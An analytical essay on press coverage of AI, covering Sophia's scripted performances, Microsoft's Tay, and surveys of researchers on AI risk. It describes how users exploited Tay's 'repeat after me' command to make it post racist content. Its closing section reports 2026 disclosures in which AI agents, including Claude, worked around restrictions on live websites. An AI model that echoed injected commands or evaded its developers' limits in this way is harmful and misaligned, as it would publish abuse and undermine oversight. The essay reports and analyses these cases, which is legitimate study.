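Riccio makes a more interesting defence, arguing that Sophia is a work of art and that critics miss the point when they judge it as technology. Riccio admits that the scripts undermine claims about the robot's AI, but argues that a performer needs only to move an audience. This seems right for a theatre, where everyone knows that somebody wrote the lines, but readers of a news interview assume that the answers are the interviewee's own. LeCun's complaint about the outlet is therefore reasonable, although "complete bullsh*t" gives the engineering too little credit.

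LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, and still talks this way. According to Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". That forecast is much more contestable than his description of Sophia, which concerned software that already existed. People who had worked on the robot largely confirmed that description.

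Sophia is still performing. *Meet Sophia the singing robot* (Ho, 2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, reports that it sang three songs with the Hong Kong Baptist University Symphony Orchestra on 29 April 2026. Hanson Robotics remains in Hong Kong, although Riccio predicted in 2021 that richer competitors would eventually crowd it out or buy it. Ho says clearly that the performer is a robot but, a decade after the "destroy humans" clip, still writes about the character as if it had an inner life. The article opens with Sophia closing "her eyes as the music swells" and giving "herself to her song", then quotes the robot's account of how it helped to write the lyrics.

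### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging services, Kik and GroupMe. Snopes (2016) reported that the chatbot imitated the chatter of a 19-year-old American woman and was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft said that Tay's replies drew on public data and that improvisational comedians had helped design the chatbot.

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed the day's events on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 users of /pol/, a section of the anonymous forum 4chan known for provocation, started a thread about Tay. They goaded the chatbot more or less at random for nearly six hours, apparently without corrupting it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody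 posted instructions on 4chan.

Microsoft started deleting the worst tweets, then took Tay offline less than 16 hours after launch, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas case study. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Its last tweet said it needed sleep after "so many conversations today". Many of the offensive posts survived only as screenshots, as the news agency AFP noted in *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). Microsoft later accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing and shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

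Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. The company first blamed Tay's learning, saying in a statement carried by Fortune (2016), "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* then blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that attackers had exploited a vulnerability. Lee described extensive filtering and testing before the launch and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but did not identify the vulnerability.

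### Did users teach Tay, or dictate to it?

Many reports said that users had taught Tay to be racist. According to The Washington Times (2016), Tay at first repeated racist comments and then began to use that language in its own tweets. BuzzFeed News reported in *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* that people had fed Tay poisonous ideas until it "began to regurgitate them on her own". Before the launch, the Microsoft researcher Kati London had told the site, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets."

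BuzzFeed's examples mostly support a simpler explanation, that users told Tay what to say. In one, a user tried to provoke an anti-Semitic remark and Tay declined to comment, so the user gave the "repeat after me" instruction and got the remark. If Tay had learned anti-Semitism from its conversations, the user would not have needed the instruction.

Other writers saw this immediately. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, called the repeating function "a poorly conceived piece of programming" the day after the launch. IFLScience wrote that nobody had created a robot that had read racist texts and believed them. Davi Ottenheimer made this case most strongly in *Repeat After Me*, on the security blog flyingpenguin. Ottenheimer looked through tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that users had "almost always" dictated the offensive ones. People then cropped their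 screenshots so that Tay seemed to be speaking unprompted.

However, Ottenheimer overstated how much others agreed. The post says The Verge "came to the same conclusion" and quotes its statement that many of Tay's nastiest tweets copied users, but leaves out the next sentence, which says that some of the weirder tweets came unprompted.

In the best-documented example, somebody asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and conceded that nobody had dictated the answer. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay said it was "made up". BuzzFeed described a game in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, and said users had tried it with a picture of Hitler.

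None of these remarks required Tay to have learned anything that day. Thomas thought the Gervais reply looked like a sentence generated from a large body of text, with related words in the wrong places. A program that didn't understand the question could give "made up" as a stock answer to almost any question about whether an event happened. The caption game needed only a function that treated every face the same way. These explanations are guesses, but they show why an unprompted remark doesn't prove that users taught it to Tay.

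Better evidence of learning would be an insult that one user dictated and Tay later used, unprompted, in a reply to someone else. Thomas first wrote that this had happened, then looked for examples, found none and withdrew the claim the same day. The search was brief, and Microsoft had already deleted many of the tweets, so it doesn't rule out learning. The best evidence is in Microsoft's own records. Lee's apology doesn't settle the question either, because Lee wrote that Microsoft expected the AI "to get better and better" through interaction, which could mean automatic learning during conversations or later retraining by engineers.

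The origin of Tay's repeating function is uncertain. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that Microsoft had borrowed rules from ALICE, an older free chatbot that matched phrases to handwritten replies. But the evidence fits this explanation poorly. In the rules Thomas found, "repeat after me" produced a refusal to play word games, and the live version of ALICE answered it with three dots. Only a different command, "repeat this", made it echo the user. Thomas acknowledged having no access to Tay's code, though Ottenheimer went on to call the result "scientific proof". An anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on Tay told Thomas that it was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI, but nobody seems to have verified this.

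Dictation therefore probably produced most of the worst tweets, and something else produced the rest. Whether Tay learned from users while it was online is still unknown.

### What went wrong in the coverage

Many reporters described Sophia's performances as if they were conversations. They could have avoided this by asking which software was running and who had written the lines. Quartz asked Goertzel about this, and he answered, two months before LeCun's tweet.

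Reporters were right that Microsoft's Tay had published racist abuse, and the company admitted it. The explanation was doubtful, because nobody outside Microsoft could fully check whether users had corrupted a learning system or simply used an unguarded command. The first explanation suggests that letting AI learn from the public is dangerous, while the second suggests that Microsoft let strangers publish whatever they liked under its name, a flaw ordinary testing should have caught. *Fortune* mentioned an earlier case that involved no learning, in which Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot to tweet passages from *Mein Kampf* in 2015 because it reposted fans' messages.

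The learning story also reached people concerned with AI risk. An article on the site of the Future of Life Institute (2016), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked who is responsible "when a machine learns to be evil". It treated this mainly as a question of legal liability, and said the question would matter far more for an autonomous weapon than for a chatbot.

The claim that Tay learned from its users began with Microsoft's marketing, not with reporters, and AI specialists repeated it. Thomas complained that TechRepublic had asked experts what went wrong and concluded that a system designed to learn from its users will reflect their behaviour. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, said at the time that Tay was mimicking offensive users and that Microsoft had not taught it what was inappropriate. No published source seems to describe how r/MachineLearning received either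 story, but the practitioners who spoke publicly about Tay disagreed.

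## Did distrust of journalism shape how practitioners judged reports of AI risk?

Some practitioners distrusted press reports of dangerous AI, but no published study shows that this distrust made them think the danger was smaller. The claim is that after seeing newspapers turn a training fault or a scripted joke into a story about rogue machines, they began to discount later reports of AI risk, and perhaps the arguments behind them.

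A practitioner who distrusts journalism may expect mistakes in any article by a generalist, or may distrust a particular report, as Batra did when newspapers said Facebook had shut down its chatbots in a panic. A practitioner may also go further, reject the risk itself and conclude that AI systems will not escape human control. The coverage of 2016 and 2017 gave good reason to distrust reporters and their reports. Rejecting the risk takes a further argument, because a newspaper's mistakes about a chatbot don't show that a computer scientist is wrong about some future system.

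### Lipton and LeCun

Lipton's essay comes close to rejecting AI risk as part of its complaint about the press. Educated people who heard what Lipton did for a living kept asking about the Singularity, which Lipton calls "a quasi-religious event with no reliable definition or connection to science". Lipton listed these questions among the signs of a misinformation epidemic, and planned a follow-up on futurists whose ideas the media wrongly treated as equal to more sober ones.

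Lipton treated talk of runaway AI as misinformation, but objected that the idea itself was vague and unscientific, and blamed the press for spreading it anyway. The Facebook story is also an unlikely cause, since the essay appeared four months before the "shutdown" headlines. Tay was already a year old, but the essay doesn't mention it.

One reader replied that critics like Lipton conflate separate ideas, and quoted an older complaint about people who mash three schools of thought into "Singularity paste". This reader didn't think much of the futurist Ray Kurzweil but wanted informed criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Kurzweil extrapolates from the falling price of computing. Other commenters attacked that with evidence about chips, and one asked why the data stopped in 1998. Yudkowsky worries that a machine much more intelligent than people might act against their interests,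 which could be true even if Kurzweil's extrapolations are wrong.

In another exchange in the thread, somebody distrusted the coverage but not the warning. One commenter complained that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had asked for a ban on AI research without fully understanding the subject. Another replied that Hawking had only warned about autonomous weapons, and that the media had exaggerated this with clickbait headlines. This correction went too far and, by blaming the press, discounted something Hawking had said. He had also spoken publicly of AI as an existential threat, as Galanos notes in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

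LeCun has used much the same language about a press story and about AI risk. In 2018 he called Sophia "complete bullsh*t". In 2023 he wrote that "AI doomism" was becoming indistinguishable from "an apocalyptic religion", a remark quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. In 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S.", according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He used the phrase again in April 2026 about the industry's hopes for large language models.

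LeCun's skepticism about reports of AI risk rests on technical reasons rather than a reflexive distrust of journalism. In 2024 he argued that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and the ability to plan, and that the leading AI systems had none of these. He thought that AI as capable as people could easily take decades. In the 2026 lecture, according to Brown University, he said that almost none of the systems now acting in the world can predict the outcomes of their actions.

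In 2026, LeCun also criticized the industry's optimism, not anyone's fear. Low expectations of current AI would explain his remarks about Sophia, catastrophe and language models, whereas distrust of reporters would explain only part of what he said about Sophia. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, told the *Journal* that he hoped LeCun was right about the risk but wanted governments involved anyway.

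### What researchers say in surveys and interviews

One interview comes closer to supporting the claim. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, a study of how people make sense of AI, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One of them, whom they call Sergio, said that at "catastrophic" or any other alarming word, "I switch off completely". By this account, the tone of a warning stops Sergio from considering its content.

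But Sergio was talking about alarming words in general and did not mention newspapers. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that anyone who wants to dismiss fearmongering can call it a "marketing ploy", but Sergio used that phrase about the idea of AI as a coworker. The study recruited people from the attendance lists of LinkedIn events, so it can illustrate a reaction but not show how common it is.

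*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger survey, with 4,260 responses from researchers who had recently published papers on AI, collected in June and July 2024. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. Slightly more named hype (5.1%) or the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%). One respondent who named hype complained that people exaggerate what AI can do or else treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

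O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to AI safety researchers' attention to speculative risks. The survey question can't support that much, because somebody whose main worry is misinformation may still think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The response rate was also only 7.6%, and people who answer such surveys may not be typical. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made this point about another survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She had ignored that survey's invitation, and suspected that it attracted junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard".

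One comparison in the 2024 data fits the claim about distrust. Among researchers who did not think artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 10% gave hype as their main worry and 1% gave existential risk or the control of AI. Among those who did think it was inevitable, 2% gave hype and 5% gave existential risk or control. People who complain about exaggeration seem to come from the group that worries less about catastrophe. But doubts about AGI could easily produce both attitudes, regardless of press coverage. A researcher who thinks AGI may never arrive has reason to call the excitement hype and not to fear the result.

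Other studies confirm the irritation without linking it to risk. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter in a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, draws on a survey of about 475 people. According to Ukrainska Pravda, 79% agreed that public perceptions of AI's capabilities are unrealistic, 74% that hype drives research, and 90% that the gap between perception and reality hinders research. The last figure may leave out respondents who saw no gap, since it is higher than the share who thought perceptions unrealistic. The questions were about what AI can do, not whether it is dangerous, and the answers don't show whom researchers blame.

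Many researchers partly blame themselves for hype. Galanos interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019, when the Facebook and Sophia stories were recent. The specialists said hype could harm their research because people might expect or fear more than they could deliver, but many admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funding. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, also holds researchers responsible for much of the hype, but cites earlier work in which some of them worried that media coverage distorts their results. Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*, interviewed 108 machine-learning researchers and treated hype as one of the difficulties of explaining their work.

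None of these studies reports asking whether press coverage had changed anyone's estimate of the risk, and none recruited its participants from r/MachineLearning.

### Other explanations

Practitioners who doubt the risk usually give technical reasons, which don't depend on the quality of press coverage. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many of these reasons to rebut them. Some sceptics say that superintelligent machines are too distant to plan for. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared proposing safety mechanisms for AGI now with trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI itself, so it makes sense to start early.

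More recent views on AI risk also differ. On a panel for The Conversation, Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University said that AI poses an existential threat because leading models are quickly gaining general abilities, while another contributor said any such risk comes from human decisions, not from the code. A researcher at a leading laboratory told Anthis and colleagues that AI models probably have no overarching goal.

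However, people can give respectable reasons for opinions they formed in some other way, and the quality of a technical judgement depends on how well the judge knows the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Some of them may therefore have met the arguments for taking the risk seriously mainly in the press, and rejected a newspaper's poor account of them. This seems the most plausible way for bad journalism to have affected expert opinion, and it could have happened even if practitioners never consciously held the press coverage against the argument.

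Practitioners may have cared as much about who was giving the warning as about who reported it. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced the public warnings of 2014 to 2018 to prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs whose knowledge of AI was questionable. A practitioner could have believed that an article reported Musk's views accurately and still ignored it because Musk was the source. The 2025 survey of experts also cites about 100 interviews by Vael Gates, which found that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical writing about risk.

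Employers' interests might also explain some of the scepticism. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. However, they were also more likely than university researchers to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), even though hype helps companies raise money.

LeCun's opinions have not always suited his employer. Dismissing fears of catastrophe may have been convenient for Meta, Facebook's parent company, where he worked in 2024. But in the same interview he disparaged language models, which another group at Meta was building. By April 2026 he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative, so his criticism of language models then suited his company, though he had been making it before he moved. Techdirt argues that alarm can also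 have a commercial motive, and that OpenAI advertised the power of its products by calling them frightening: "The paranoia is the marketing." Since companies can profit from both alarm and reassurance, we can infer little about why someone holds either view from the fact that they work for one.

Other researchers object that speculation about the future hides harms that AI is already causing, as Lipton did when he contrasted sentient machines with discrimination by algorithms. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a quarrel between people who work on such harms and people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans want. It calls this division a caricature but traces much of the real disagreement to how likely each side thinks uncontrollable AI is.

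The first group complains that existential risk draws money and attention away from present harms. Bristow and colleagues also record the group's accusation that the alignment side fabricated a story about an AI trying to kill its operator. Here a false story about a rogue machine does count against people who warn of such machines. But the group has many other complaints, including poor analogies with nuclear weapons and probabilities based on no evidence, so the story is unlikely to have decided many people's views.

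No published study seems to separate these explanations from distrust of the press. An experiment could begin to do so by showing some practitioners a debunked story before asking all of them to estimate the risk from AI.

### How much should a false story count?

Probability theory can show how a sensational story ought to affect someone's beliefs, even if it can't show how such stories did affect practitioners. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a practitioner thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems are on course to escape human control. Newspapers like the subject so much that the chance of a rogue-machine story appearing this month is 80%, whether or not the danger is real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the probability of danger after the story appears:

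(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10

The practitioner should still think the chance is 10%. For the story to lower it to about 5%, newspapers would have to be half as likely to print such stories when the danger was real as when it wasn't, and it is hard to see why they would be. So it is a mistake to treat a silly article as evidence against the danger. Somebody who believed the story about Facebook's chatbots and raised their estimate from 10% to 20% should return to 10% after learning the truth, not drop below it.

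New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, an essay critical of AI alarm, reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It describes Yudkowsky's ideas as the product of an online community that had spent years obsessing over one subject. "That does not make them wrong", it adds, but it recommends approaching them with scepticism.

Readers who discount newspaper reports of AI's dangers should also discount reports of its benefits. One of the British studies that Nielsen reviewed found that coverage tended to present AI as capable of solving nearly any problem.

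Sceptics have a better argument. If AI were becoming hard to control, reporters should eventually find some real cases, so years of only false ones might be evidence against the danger. Suppose the chance of at least one well-documented case by now is 50% if the danger is real and 10% if it is not. A practitioner who initially thought the danger was 10% likely to be real should then lower that estimate to about 6% if no case has appeared, but raise it to about 36% if one has.

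### What developers disclosed in 2026

There are now well-documented cases of AI misbehavior. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own agents, according to a *Fortune* report that month. A week earlier, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of those cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

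Practitioners can't easily dismiss these as a reporter's misunderstanding, because the developers published them. *Fortune*'s headline called OpenAI's cases "rogue AI incidents", and someone who learned in 2017 to skip headlines like that would have missed a report with a much firmer basis. The companies could still be advertising how powerful their products are, though that seems a strained reading of Anthropic's report, since the company called the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

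It is much less clear how far the cases should raise anyone's estimate of catastrophe. They show that current systems sometimes evade limits their developers set, which is far from escaping human control altogether. Some such incidents would probably happen even if the larger danger were small, because agents that pursue a task too persistently will run into restrictions. Anyone who thinks the incidents are almost as likely without the danger as with it should barely change their estimate. But practitioners who had become less worried because the only cases in the news were false no longer have that reason.

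The disclosures partly support LeCun's latest argument, made in April, that building systems that act without predicting the consequences "might be dangerous". They fit less well with his 2024 claim that language models merely regurgitate what they have learned, because getting around a restriction on a live website usually takes more than repetition.

There seems to be no published survey on whether the disclosures changed practitioners' minds. O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in 2024, and LeCun gave his lecture before most of OpenAI's cases happened.
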